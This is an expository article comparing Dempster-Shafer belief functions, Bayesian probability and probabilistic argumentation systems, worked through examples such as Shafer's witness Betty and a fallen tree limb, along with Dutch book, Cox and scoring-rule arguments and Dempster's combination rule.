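# Dempster-Shafer belief functions, Bayesian probability and probabilistic argumentation systems

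## Uncertain evidence and the tools for reasoning about it

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for drawing conclusions from evidence that may be unreliable or incomplete. Arthur Dempster, a statistician at Harvard, laid its foundations in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer gave it its present form in a 1976 book. The main alternative is Bayesian probability, which expresses uncertainty about any proposition as one number between 0 and 1. Dempster-Shafer theory uses two numbers, a belief and a plausibility, and the gap between them shows how much the evidence leaves open. Probabilistic argumentation systems, a later and related approach, express the evidence in propositional logic, attach probabilities to the assumptions behind it, and calculate the probability that the evidence proves a conclusion.

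An example from Shafer's conference talk *Probability judgement* (2016) illustrates most of the disagreement. Shafer supposes that his friend Betty is reliable with probability 0.9 and unreliable with probability 0.1. She tells him that a tree limb has fallen on his car. What she says is true if she is reliable, but it may also be true if she is not, because a careless witness can be right by luck. How strongly should he believe her?

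The only number in the story is the probability that Betty is reliable, but the question is whether a limb fell on the car. A Bayesian will also want to know how often limbs fall on cars and what Betty tends to say when she is unreliable. A Dempster-Shafer theorist is willing to answer from her testimony and that probability alone. A probabilistic argumentation system treats her reliability as an assumption that, if true, implies that the limb fell.

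### Answers and their probabilities

All of them start with a question and a set of possible answers, exactly one of which must be true. Shafer calls this set a frame of discernment. For the car, it has two members, "a limb fell on it" and "no limb fell on it". A proposition is a set of these answers, and it is true when it contains the true answer.

Choosing a frame takes judgement. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, gives the example of Sherlock Holmes at the scene of a burglary. If the clues point to an inside job, the frame has to distinguish insiders from outsiders. If other clues suggest a tall burglar, but an insider might have had a stool, the frame also has to include that possibility.

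A probability distribution gives each answer in the frame a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers sum to 1. The probability of a proposition is the sum of the numbers for the answers in it. This property, called additivity, means that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation always sum to 1. If the probability that a limb fell is 0.9, the probability that none fell must be 0.1. Dempster-Shafer belief does not have to be additive.

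Conditional probability describes how the numbers change when you learn something. The probability of A given B is the share of B's probability that A also covers:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose that 10 nights in 100 are stormy, and that limbs come down on 4 of the stormy nights and on 1 of the calm ones. The probability of a fallen limb on any given night is 0.05, but given a storm it is 4/10, or 0.4. Bayes' theorem reverses the direction of the inference, from the evidence E back to a hypothesis H:

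P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

If you find a limb on the ground in the morning, the probability that there was a storm is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 0.8. The 0.1 is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. The 0.4 is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The 0.05 is the probability of the evidence whether or not the hypothesis is true. The 0.8 is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

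Shafer once did a larger calculation of this kind to judge which of two rooms in his Kansas house was older, the one with a concrete floor or the one with an oak floor. His frame combined that question with whether the partition between the rooms stood on the concrete floor or on a separate foundation, and whether it had once been an outside wall. Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, and he ruled one out.

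Shafer set the priors from one of his five clues, that the partition looked like an original outside wall. The other four supplied likelihoods. For each of these, he judged only how many times more likely the clue was under some answers than under the rest, because any common factor cancels out in Bayes' theorem. The concrete under the partition seemed to be part of the concrete floor (100 times), the footing under the oak floor looked too weak for an outside wall (twice), stubs in the attic suggested an old roof over the concrete room (100 times), and a neighbour thought the original building had been a quarry office (one and a half times).

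| Older room | Partition stands on | Once an outside wall? | Prior | Relative likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Concrete floor | Yes | 0.32 | 30,000 | 0.9602 |
| Concrete | Separate foundation | Yes | 0.32 | 300 | 0.0096 |
| Oak | Separate foundation | Yes | 0.32 | 2 | 0.0001 |
| Oak | Concrete floor | No | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Concrete | Concrete floor | No | 0.01 | 30,000 | 0.0300 |
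| Concrete | Separate foundation | No | 0.01 | 3 | under 0.0001 |
| Oak | Separate foundation | No | 0.01 | 1 | under 0.0001 |

The rows in which the concrete room is older add up to 0.66 before the four clues and 0.9998 after them. (Shafer's slide prints 0.98, which is what he got from a separate belief-function analysis, but the Bayesian column does not add up to that.)

Shafer could multiply the four likelihoods only because he judged the clues to be independent given the true answer. Two events are independent when the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities, so learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a second friend, Sally, is also reliable with probability 0.9 and also reports the fallen limb. If the two women's reliability is independent, the probability is 0.81 that both are reliable, 0.01 that neither is,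 and 0.99 that at least one is.

It is easy to multiply probabilities by mistake when pieces of evidence are not independent. If Betty and Sally both say that they heard a burglar in the house, but a dog could have made the noise, they may be wrong for the same reason. Shafer's solution is to treat the possibility of a dog as a separate question. The evidence about the dog, about Betty and about Sally can then reasonably be treated as independent.

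### Propositions and proof

Probabilistic argumentation also uses propositional symbols, each of which stands for a statement that is either true or false. Here, *reliable* stands for "Betty is reliable" and *limb* for "a limb fell on the car". The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A clause is one or more symbols, negated or not, joined by ∨. Betty's testimony amounts to the rule "if *reliable*, then *limb*", which can be written as the clause ¬*reliable* ∨ *limb* (either she is unreliable or the limb fell). A knowledge base is a collection of such clauses.

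The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* defines one proposition as entailing another when the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. With two symbols, there are four possible worlds. Betty's clause rules out the one in which she is reliable and no limb fell. In the remaining worlds, *limb* is true wherever *reliable* is, so the clause and *reliable* together entail *limb*, although the clause alone does not.

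Suppose you walk outside and find the car untouched. That adds ¬*limb* to the knowledge base, and no world is left in which Betty is reliable. The clause, ¬*limb* and *reliable* are inconsistent, meaning they cannot all be true. An inconsistent set entails every proposition, including both that the limb fell and that it did not, because there is no world in which the whole set is true and the proposition false. Any method that adds up the probability of proofs must therefore exclude those that rest on a contradiction.

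The possible worlds of a logical language form a frame of discernment, because exactly one of them is actual. In the 1993 conference paper *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning*, Kohlas and Monney (2013) used this fact to connect logic with Dempster's mathematics. Each clause restricts the frame to the worlds in which the clause is true, and a hypothesis has a proof when it is true in every remaining world.

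### Is it true, or does the evidence prove it?

Much of the dispute is about whether a number like 0.9 is the probability that the hypothesis h is true or the probability that the evidence proves h. In *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, written for a 1985 workshop, Cohen (2013) credited this distinction to Shafer and described it as a shift of attention from the truth of a hypothesis to the interpretation of the evidence.

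In the car example, the probability that Betty's report proves a limb fell is 0.9, because the report is proof only if she is reliable. The probability that a limb fell could be higher, since one may have fallen even if she is unreliable. It could also be lower, if limbs fall on cars so rarely that her report makes you doubt her. *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Shafer's own paper for the 1985 workshop, explains the difference by what the known chances apply to. In the Bayesian's model examples, they apply directly to the answers to the question at hand (did a limb fall?), while in the examples behind belief functions they may apply only to the answers to a related question (is Betty reliable?).

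The two probabilities can differ greatly. Kohlas and Monney describe a burglar alarm that also responds to other causes, such as earthquake vibrations, and put the probability that such a cause is present at 0.01. Suppose the alarm sounds. If no other cause is present, there must be a burglar, so the evidence proves a burglary with probability 0.99. But suppose also that burglars come on one night in 10,000, the alarm works with probability 0.95 (Kohlas and Monney's figure), and a broken alarm stays silent. Bayes' theorem then puts the probability of a burglary at about 0.01, because false alarms outnumber real ones by roughly a hundred to one.

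Neither figure contains a mistake. The 0.99 comes from a model with no information about how often burglaries occur. Anyone who has that information and is deciding whether to call the police should use it. A Dempster-Shafer theorist would agree, and would combine it with the rest of the evidence. It is harder to decide what to say when nobody knows the burglary rate.

In other cases provability is what people want to know. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and one of the main advocates of Bayesian methods in AI, gave an example in his 1988 book and later quoted it to a mailing list in *Re: Bayesian Networks and Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1999). A school is drawing up its timetable, and one teacher has an 80 percent chance of being unable to teach on Mondays and Thursdays. A colleague dislikes teaching on Tuesdays and will talk her way out of it if any other timetable is feasible. She wants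 to know how likely it is that no other timetable will be feasible.

Suppose that every feasible timetable gives her a Tuesday class if the first teacher is unavailable, and that half of them do if he is free. The probability that she cannot avoid a Tuesday class is then 0.8. A Bayesian model that treats all feasible timetables as equally likely gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the probability that she gets a Tuesday class if she does nothing to avoid it.

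Pearl concluded that what Shafer calls belief "has nothing to do with our belief that Q is true", where Q is the proposition in question, and that the name is misleading. By contrast, Smith (2022), in *Respecting evidence*, offers belief functions as a model of a person's actual degrees of belief, on the grounds that those degrees should respect the available evidence.

### From Dempster's papers to the Fribourg systems

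The reasoning that gives 0.99 for Betty and Sally is older than Bayes' theorem. George Hooper, an English bishop, published a rule for agreeing witnesses in 1699 that yields the same number, and Jacob Bernoulli and Johann Heinrich Lambert used similar arguments in the following century. The modern theory began with papers Dempster published between 1966 and 1968. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Arthur P. Dempster*, he wanted to repair fiducial inference, R. A. Fisher's method for getting probabilities about an unknown quantity from data without a prior. Fisher had not been able to extend it to discrete data such as counts. Dempster's solution, which he set out most generally in a 1967 paper on upper and lower probabilities, allowed some probability to be assigned to "don't know", counting neither for nor against an assertion. Shafer took Dempster's course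 at Harvard in 1971 and soon began to apply the same calculus to evidence of any kind, statistical or not. In his 1976 book, *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence*, Shafer treated Dempster's lower probabilities as degrees of belief in their own right and dropped the idea that they were lower bounds on a class of Bayesian probabilities.

AI researchers took up the book in 1981, when three papers at a conference in Vancouver recommended it for reasoning under uncertainty. Jeff Barnett, who wrote one of them, coined the name "Dempster-Shafer theory". Many in the field were then building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement with hand-written rules. In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, another paper from the 1985 workshop, Wise and Henrion (2013) observed that most of these researchers had not found probability very appealing. That workshop,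 in Los Angeles, was the first of a series on uncertainty in AI at which Bayesians and their critics argued in person. In 1987 Kathryn Laskey, in *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013), named probability and belief functions as the two leading contenders.

Kohlas and Monney developed the logical version at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland in the early 1990s. They built on proposals by Laskey and Lehner in 1989 and by Provan in 1990, and on existing programs that tracked the assumptions behind each conclusion. Rolf Haenni and others extended this work into probabilistic argumentation, which Haenni, Romeijn and colleagues describe as representing part of the available knowledge with logical premises and the rest with a probability space. Dempster returned to belief functions for the last two decades of his research career. He died on 30 January 2026, aged 96. His best-known paper, on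 a statistical method called the EM algorithm, has more than 70,000 citations, but he thought his work on belief functions was more important.

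## The Bayesian case for one probability per proposition

Bayesians hold that a rational person has a single probability function covering everything relevant to the question. If she learns only that E is true, her new probability for any proposition A should be her old P(A | E). Philosophers call this rule conditionalization.

Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argued for a strong version of this view: AI researchers did not need their many other schemes for handling uncertainty, because "probability is all that is needed". For Cheeseman, a probability measures someone's belief in a proposition given particular evidence, so no proposition has a probability of its own. Two people who have seen different things can give the fallen limb different probabilities without either being wrong. He thought most objections came from people who took probabilities to be frequencies and therefore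 believed that a Bayesian needs a long record of similar cases. The statistician Dennis Lindley was just as confident, and in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) he issued the challenge that anything the alternatives can do, probability can do better.

Suppose someone believes to degree 0.4 that a limb fell on the car and to degree 0.4 that none did. Dempster-Shafer theory allows this and leaves the other 0.2 uncommitted. Bayesians have three main arguments that she is making a mistake.

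### The Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. Suppose the woman's degrees of belief are also her prices. She will pay or accept $0.40 for a ticket that pays $1 if a limb fell, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if no limb fell. A bookmaker buys one of each from her for $0.80. One of the tickets has to win, so she pays out $1 and loses $0.20 whatever happened to the car. If both her prices were $0.60, the bookmaker would sell her both tickets for $1.20 and she would collect only $1.

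The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* states that anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is open to a sure loss of this kind. Conversely, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to someone whose prices obey them. Frank Ramsey, who mentioned the argument in passing in 1926, seems to have cared less about the money than about the inconsistency behind it. He wrote that such a person's choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him". The woman in the example would never sell a guaranteed dollar whole for $0.80, but she sells it at that price when it is split into two pieces.

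David Lewis devised a similar argument for conditionalization. Recall the nights on which the probability of a storm is 0.1 and the probability of a fallen limb given a storm is 0.4. Suppose someone accepts these figures but plans to put the probability of a fallen limb at only 0.3 if she learns that there was a storm. The evening before, a bookmaker sells her three tickets at prices that she considers fair:

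| Ticket pays | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if there is a storm and a limb falls | $0.04 |
| $0.40 if there is no storm | $0.36 |
| $0.10 if there is a storm | $0.01 |

She has spent $0.41. On a calm night she gets back $0.40. On a stormy night she gets $0.10 from the third ticket and sells the first, which is now a bet on the limb alone, back to the bookmaker at her new price of $0.30. She again receives $0.40, so she loses a cent either way. This works only if the bookmaker knows her plan in advance. Bas van Fraassen has argued that rationality does not require anyone to adopt a particular rule for updating.

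The weakest premise is the link between belief and betting. Huber, in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, points out that a sensible person might bet 5.2 euros to 4.8 on a sunny day tomorrow but refuse the same bet at 520,000 euros to 480,000. Bets that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. In the encyclopedia's example, a man has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not $4 on both.

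Measuring the stakes in utility, which is how much the person values each outcome, instead of money deals with some of these cases. It does not help with the premise that matters most to a Dempster-Shafer theorist, that a person must buy and sell a bet at the same price. Someone who buys at $0.40 but sells only at $0.60 avoids the loss. However, Shafer acknowledged in 1981 that Bayesians could use bets to explain what their numbers meant, and that nobody had given belief functions such an interpretation.

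### Cox's theorem

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published an argument that derives the rules of probability without using bets. It starts from a few axioms and uses Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", as Cox (1961) explained in *The Algebra of Probable Inference*.

Write b(A | B) for the degree of belief in A given B, and assume that it is a single number. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, states the two main conditions. There must be a function S that gives the belief in a negation, and a function F that gives the belief in a conjunction:

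b(not A | B) = S( b(A | B) )

b(A and C | B) = F( b(C | A and B), b(A | B) )

Probabilities meet these conditions with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. Cox argued in the other direction, from the conditions to probability. You can build up the belief in "A and C and D" in two orders, and the results must agree, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z). If this holds for all numbers and F is smooth enough, F must be multiplication, perhaps after a change of scale. Further equations of this kind determine S. The degrees of belief are then probabilities, or can be turned into probabilities by a change of scale.

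Dempster-Shafer belief violates the condition on negation. Before anyone reports on the car, the belief that a limb fell and the belief that none fell are both 0. If Betty then says that no limb fell, the belief that one fell stays at 0, but the belief that none fell rises to 0.9. No function S can map 0 to both 0 and 0.9.

Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, divided Cox's premises into seven named properties so that critics of probability could say which one they rejected. They noted that Dempster-Shafer theory does not represent each degree of belief by a single number, and does not let belief in a proposition determine belief in its negation. But they thought its basic departure was leaving some well-defined propositions without a degree of belief.

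Halpern considers representing a belief by a single number already a strong assumption, because it makes any two beliefs comparable. You would have to be either equally confident that a limb fell on Shafer's car and that it will rain in Lisbon next Tuesday, or more confident of one than the other.

He also showed that the theorem needs more than the two conditions. He constructed a finite example with S(x) = 1 − x and a smooth, increasing F in which the degrees of belief cannot be rescaled into probabilities. This is possible because a finite set of propositions produces only finitely many values, so the equation for F need not hold for all numbers. The theorem can be repaired by assuming so many propositions that their degrees of belief come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, or by adding irrelevant propositions, such as the results of coin tosses, until they do. Halpern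 found all the repairs he knew of rather strong and arguably unnatural.

*From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) derives probabilities without the requirements of continuity and density, and without even assuming that all degrees of plausibility can be ranked. Instead, it requires its system of plausible reasoning to preserve certain properties of ordinary propositional logic. The evidence has to be a propositional formula, though, and a reader could reasonably doubt that all evidence has that form.

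### Scoring rules

Lindley's own argument, from 1982, scores degrees of belief like weather forecasts, with a penalty for each that depends on its distance from the truth. A common penalty is the squared distance from 1 if the proposition is true and from 0 if it is false. The woman with 0.4 and 0.4 gets 0.36 for the true proposition and 0.16 for the false one, or 0.52 in total. With 0.5 and 0.5 she would have got 0.50, whatever happened to the car.

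Dempster-Shafer theory's numbers for Betty's report have the same problem. A belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and 0 that none did gets a penalty of 0.01 if one fell and 1.81 if not. The pair 0.95 and 0.05 gets a lower penalty in both cases, 0.005 if a limb fell and 1.805 if not.

Lindley's result covers many other penalties too. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, lists its assumptions:

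- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each proposition.
- It is irrational to hold degrees of belief if others would never do worse and would sometimes do better.
- One number stands for certain truth and another for certain falsehood.
- The penalty changes smoothly with the degree of belief.

Let f(x, 1) be the penalty for a belief of x in a true proposition and f(x, 0) the penalty for a belief of x in a false one, and let f′ be the slope of f as x changes. Lindley proved that rational degrees of belief must become probabilities under this formula:

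P(x) = f′(x, 0) / ( f′(x, 0) − f′(x, 1) )

With squared distances, the formula gives P(x) = x, so the degrees of belief must already be probabilities. With cubed distances, they need not be. If one of three equally likely suspects is guilty, the best number to state for each is about 0.41. These numbers add up to 1.24, but the formula converts each to 1/3. Lindley's conclusion is therefore weaker than additivity. Many later versions of the argument reach additivity by allowing only strictly proper scores, under which anyone whose beliefs are probabilities expects her own numbers to do better than any others.

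Lindley concluded that belief functions fail his test. Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers (1991), in *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems*, replied that large classes of them pass. But when the penalties are added together, a belief function can pass only if some formula turns it into a probability, as when every belief is the square of a probability. The beliefs from Betty's report do not meet this condition. The 0 converts to 0 because it stands for certain falsehood, so the 0.9 would have to convert to 1, which is reserved for certain truth.

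Goodman and his co-authors had a better reply, which was to question whether the penalties should be added. If they are combined in another way, some degrees of belief that no formula can turn into probabilities pass the test. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, has since limited this reply by extending the main theorem about strictly proper scores to scores that are not sums. A Dempster-Shafer theorist can still refuse to be scored on one number per proposition. It is unclear how Bayesians could score anything else, since Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue in *Scoring imprecise credences* that no strictly proper rule exists for beliefs represented by sets of probability functions.

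### Betty's report with the missing numbers

To answer the question about the car, a Bayesian has to add two numbers to the story. One is the prior probability that a limb fell, say 0.05. The other is q, the probability that Betty would make this report if she were unreliable, which we can take to be the same whether or not a limb fell. A reliable Betty reports the truth. The probability of her report is then 0.9 + 0.1q if a limb fell and 0.1q if none did, and Bayes' theorem gives

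P(limb | report) = 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1q) / [ 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.1q) + 0.95 × 0.1q ]

If q is 0.5, the answer is 0.50. If q is 0.01, it is about 0.98.

The answers differ because the report is also evidence about Betty. A reliable Betty reports a fallen limb only 5 percent of the time, since that is how often one falls. If an unreliable Betty makes the same report half the time (q = 0.5), the probability that she is reliable drops from 0.9 to 0.47. If an unreliable Betty would hardly ever make it, the probability rises to 0.98. It stays at 0.9 only when q is 0.05, and the probability of a fallen limb is then 0.905, very close to the Dempster-Shafer belief.

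Wise and Henrion observed of a similar story that a naive Bayesian cannot produce a posterior without these extra numbers. Bayesians reply to those who would rather leave them out that the answer still depends on the prior and on q.

### Representing weak evidence

What if you have little idea what the prior or q should be? One approach is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with other plausible values:

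| Prior | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Suppose it is worth walking home to check the car if the probability that a limb fell on it is above 0.3. Then the walk is worthwhile in every case but one, and you only need to think harder if limbs hardly ever fall and Betty tends to invent such stories.

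Another approach is to put a probability distribution over the unknown number q. This is called a second-order distribution because it is a distribution over probabilities. If q is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.01, its average is 0.255, and using that average in the formula gives a posterior of 0.66. The posterior after a single report depends only on the average, but the rest of the distribution matters when more evidence arrives.

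Cheeseman used dice to make this point. The probability of a six is 1/6 if you know that a die is fair, and also if you know that it is loaded but not which face it favours. Suppose a loaded die lands on its favoured face half the time and on each of the others a tenth of the time. After one six, the probability that the next throw is a six rises to 0.30, and after two sixes to 0.43. For the fair die it remains 1/6. The two states of knowledge start with the same probability but differ in how easily evidence can change it. Whether this adequately represents having no evidence is a separate dispute.

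Sometimes the evidence is hard to put into words. You half hear something in the night that might be wind, and your probability of a storm rises from 0.1 to 0.7, but you don't become certain of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Richard Jeffrey's rule as the most widely accepted treatment of such cases. You keep the probabilities conditional on a storm and on no storm, and average them using the new probabilities of each as weights. A fallen tree limb has a probability of 0.4 given a storm and about 0.01 otherwise, so its new probability is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.28.

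### Bayesian networks

A probability function over everything relevant can require far more numbers than any expert could supply. Wise and Henrion noted that a full distribution over m true-or-false propositions requires 2^m − 1 numbers. For 20 propositions, that is 1,048,575.

Bayesian networks, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, reduce the number by recording which propositions depend directly on which others. Each proposition is a node in a diagram, and arrows run to it from the propositions that directly influence it, its parents. For Betty's report, an arrow runs from *storm* to *limb*, and arrows run from *limb* and *reliable* to *report*. The full distribution is the product of one factor for each node:

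P(storm, limb, reliable, report) = P(storm) × P(limb | storm) × P(reliable) × P(report | limb, reliable)

The factors need 1, 2, 1 and 4 numbers, a total of 8 instead of 15. The saving grows quickly with the number of propositions. If none of the 20 propositions has more than three parents, 160 numbers are enough. The network still defines a probability for every combination of propositions, so you can use it to compute any probability involving them. If you learn that there was a storm, for example, the probability of a fallen limb before Betty's report rises from 0.05 to 0.4. With q at 0.5, her report then raises it to 0.93, compared with 0.50 if you didn't know about the storm.

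In 1988 the statisticians Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published a method for doing such calculations in expert systems. F. P. Kelly, discussing their paper, called it an important step towards extending expert-system techniques to handle uncertainty.

The saving comes from the missing arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption. Leaving out the arrow from *storm* to *report* assumes that once you know whether a limb fell and whether Betty is reliable, knowing the weather doesn't help you predict what she will say. Cheeseman defended such assumptions as the only consistent choice when you have no information about an interaction, but they can still be wrong. In the example where a dog might have misled both Betty and Sally, a network without arrows from the dog to their reports gives too high a probability of a burglar.

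## The Dempster-Shafer case for belief drawn from evidence

When Bayesians ask for the missing numbers in Betty's story, Shafer replies that he has no evidence for them. He has met witnesses like Betty and found 90 percent of them reliable, but he has no comparable experience of limbs falling on his car, or of what Betty says when she is careless. So he assigns probabilities to whether Betty is reliable, and uses her report to connect that question to the one about the car.

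If Betty is reliable, a limb fell on the car. If she is not, her report is no evidence either way. Shafer gives her a 0.9 probability of being reliable, so he has a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that none did. The belief of 0 means only that Betty has given him no reason to think the car is untouched, whereas a probability of 0 would mean he had ruled that out. The plausibility that a limb fell is 1, because nothing counts against it, and the plausibility that none fell is 0.1.

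Shafer, in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, pointed out that the earlier witnesses had told him about other things, never about a tree falling on his car, so the 90 percent is a frequency of reliable witnesses, not of fallen trees. Betty's reliability is connected to the car only on this occasion. He thought belief functions were most useful in cases like this, where there are good statistics for related questions but none for the question itself. Pearl might guess the burglary rate in Los Angeles, but it is not obvious how that rate applies to his own house on a particular sunny afternoon.

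A Bayesian will object that the report is also evidence about Betty, so the 0.9 should change. Shafer keeps it because he would have to invent the two extra probabilities that a Bayesian analysis uses, and he feared that such speculation would overwhelm what little evidence there is. He conceded that if someone does have evidence for all the probabilities, Pearl's question is "very cogent". Pearl asked why anyone should care about the probability that the evidence proves the hypothesis when they could work out the probability that the hypothesis is true. Shafer's case for belief functions therefore depends on how often evidence for all the probabilities is unavailable.

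### Mass, belief and plausibility

Betty's report has only two possible meanings. For an example with three, suppose that one of Alice, Bob and Carol committed a burglary. The frame of discernment is {Alice, Bob, Carol}. A witness says she saw Alice climb through the window. You think the probability is 0.5 that she got a good look at Alice, 0.3 that she could tell only that the person was a woman, and 0.2 that she saw nothing useful.

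A mass function m gives every set of answers a number from 0 to 1. The numbers sum to 1, and the empty set normally gets 0. The sets with positive mass are the focal sets. Here there are three:

m({Alice}) = 0.5

m({Alice, Carol}) = 0.3

m({Alice, Bob, Carol}) = 0.2

The 0.3 belongs to the two women together, and no part of it belongs to either of them separately. Belief and plausibility are sums of masses:

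Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over all non-empty sets B that lie inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of m(B) over all sets B that overlap A = 1 − Bel(not A)

| The burglar is | Mass | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Carol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alice or Bob | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alice or Carol | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bob or Carol | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alice, Bob or Carol | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

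The belief that a woman did it is 0.8, because either a good look at Alice or a glimpse of a woman would prove it. There is no positive evidence against Carol, so the belief that she did it is 0. The plausibility that she did it is 0.5, because she remains a possibility unless the witness recognised Alice.

You can also work backwards from the beliefs to the masses with a formula called Möbius inversion. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, gives it for any non-empty set A, where |A| is the number of answers in A:

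m(A) = the sum of (−1)^(|A| − |B|) × Bel(B) over all sets B that lie inside A

The formula adds and subtracts beliefs to remove whatever belongs to a smaller set. For the two women, m = 0.8 − 0.5 − 0 = 0.3. For the whole frame, subtracting the beliefs in the three pairs from 1 and adding back the beliefs in the three individuals gives m = 1 − (0.5 + 0.8 + 0) + (0.5 + 0 + 0) = 0.2.

Möbius inversion also shows that some sets of numbers are not belief functions. Suppose someone claims a belief of 0 in the guilt of each suspect and 0.5 in the guilt of each pair. The formula gives the whole frame a mass of 1 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5, and no evidence can have a negative share. Denœux (2020), in *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets*, states the general condition, which is called complete monotonicity. For two propositions, it requires that

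Bel(A or B) ≥ Bel(A) + Bel(B) − Bel(A and B)

Similar inequalities apply to three or more propositions. The numbers in the last example satisfy the inequality for two propositions but not the one for three.

### Negation, ignorance and discounting

If every focal set contains only one answer, any focal set that overlaps a proposition also lies inside it. Belief and plausibility are then equal, and both are ordinary probabilities. A Dempster-Shafer theorist can therefore accept any probability distribution that the evidence justifies.

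Smith argues that the real difference between belief functions and probability functions is that, with belief functions, evidence can support a set of answers without supporting any of its members in particular. He treats non-additivity as a consequence of this. Suppose you know only that the burglar is twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A belief function lets you put a mass of 2/3 on {Alice, Carol} and 1/3 on {Bob}. A probability function also has to divide the 2/3 between Alice and Carol, and you may have no evidence about how to do it.

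The treatment of negation follows from this. Beliefs in a proposition and its negation need not sum to 1, as probabilities must:

Bel(A) + Bel(not A) = 1 − the mass of the focal sets that overlap both A and not A

With Betty's report, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.1. Assigning that 0.1 to "no limb fell" would mean assuming that Betty is wrong whenever she is unreliable.

Before Betty says anything, all the mass is on the whole frame. This is the vacuous belief function, in which both beliefs are 0 and both plausibilities are 1. Shafer recalled that this way of representing ignorance helped attract readers to his 1976 book.

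Another was discounting, a way to weaken evidence from a source that you do not fully trust. If r is the probability that the source is trustworthy, you multiply every mass by r and add the remaining 1 − r to the whole frame:

m′(A) = r × m(A), for every set A except the whole frame

m′(frame) = r × m(frame) + (1 − r)

If you heard about the burglary from a neighbour who passes on stories accurately with probability 0.8, the masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.40, 0.24 and 0.36, and the belief that a woman did it drops from 0.8 to 0.64. George Hooper's 1699 rule for testimony passed from one person to another is a special case of this. If Betty says that Sally said a limb fell, and each is reliable with probability 0.9, his rule gives a belief of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 that it fell and leaves the other 0.19 uncommitted.

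### How Dempster's rule works

Dempster's 1967 paper contains the mathematics behind all of this. He started with a set Ω of possible states of the evidence and a probability P for each. For Betty, Ω is {reliable, unreliable}, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A function Γ then assigns to each state the set of answers that are possible if that state is the true one:

Γ(reliable) = {limb}

Γ(unreliable) = {limb, no limb}

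Dempster called Γ a multivalued mapping because it can map one state to several answers. The mass of a set is the total probability of the states that Γ maps to exactly that set. The belief in a proposition is the total probability of the states that guarantee it.

Now suppose Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9, says something about the car too. To combine the two reports, you list every pair of states and multiply their probabilities, assuming that Betty's reliability is independent of Sally's. You then work out what each pair implies by keeping only the answers that both states allow.

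| Who is reliable | Probability | If both say a limb fell | If Betty says one fell and Sally says none did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | A limb fell | Impossible |
| Only Betty | 0.09 | A limb fell | A limb fell |
| Only Sally | 0.09 | A limb fell | No limb fell |
| Neither | 0.01 | Either answer | Either answer |

When the witnesses agree, at least one of them is reliable in each of the first three rows, so the belief that a limb fell is 0.99. When they contradict each other, they cannot both be reliable, and the 0.81 in the first row is the conflict. Removing that row and dividing the others by the remaining 0.19 gives a belief of 0.09/0.19, or about 0.474, that a limb fell, and the same belief that none fell. About 0.053 is uncommitted.

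Dempster's rule does this for any two mass functions m1 and m2. With K for the conflict,

K = the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs B and C with no answer in common

m(A) = [ the sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all pairs B and C whose common answers are exactly A ] / (1 − K)

If K is 1, the two bodies of evidence completely contradict each other and the rule cannot combine them. The order of combination does not affect the result, and neither does adding a vacuous belief function.

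The division by 1 − K is ordinary conditional probability, applied to the states of the evidence. Pichon discusses an apparent contradiction. The rule assumes that the witnesses' reliability is independent, but after the rescaling it no longer is, because if Sally is reliable, Betty cannot be. He answers that their reliability was independent before anyone compared the reports. The comparison ruled out the case in which both are reliable, which lowered the probability that Betty is reliable from 0.9 to 0.474. He also treats a large conflict as a warning that the sources may not be independent or reliable. In a much-debated example by Lotfi Zadeh, the conflict is 0.9999.

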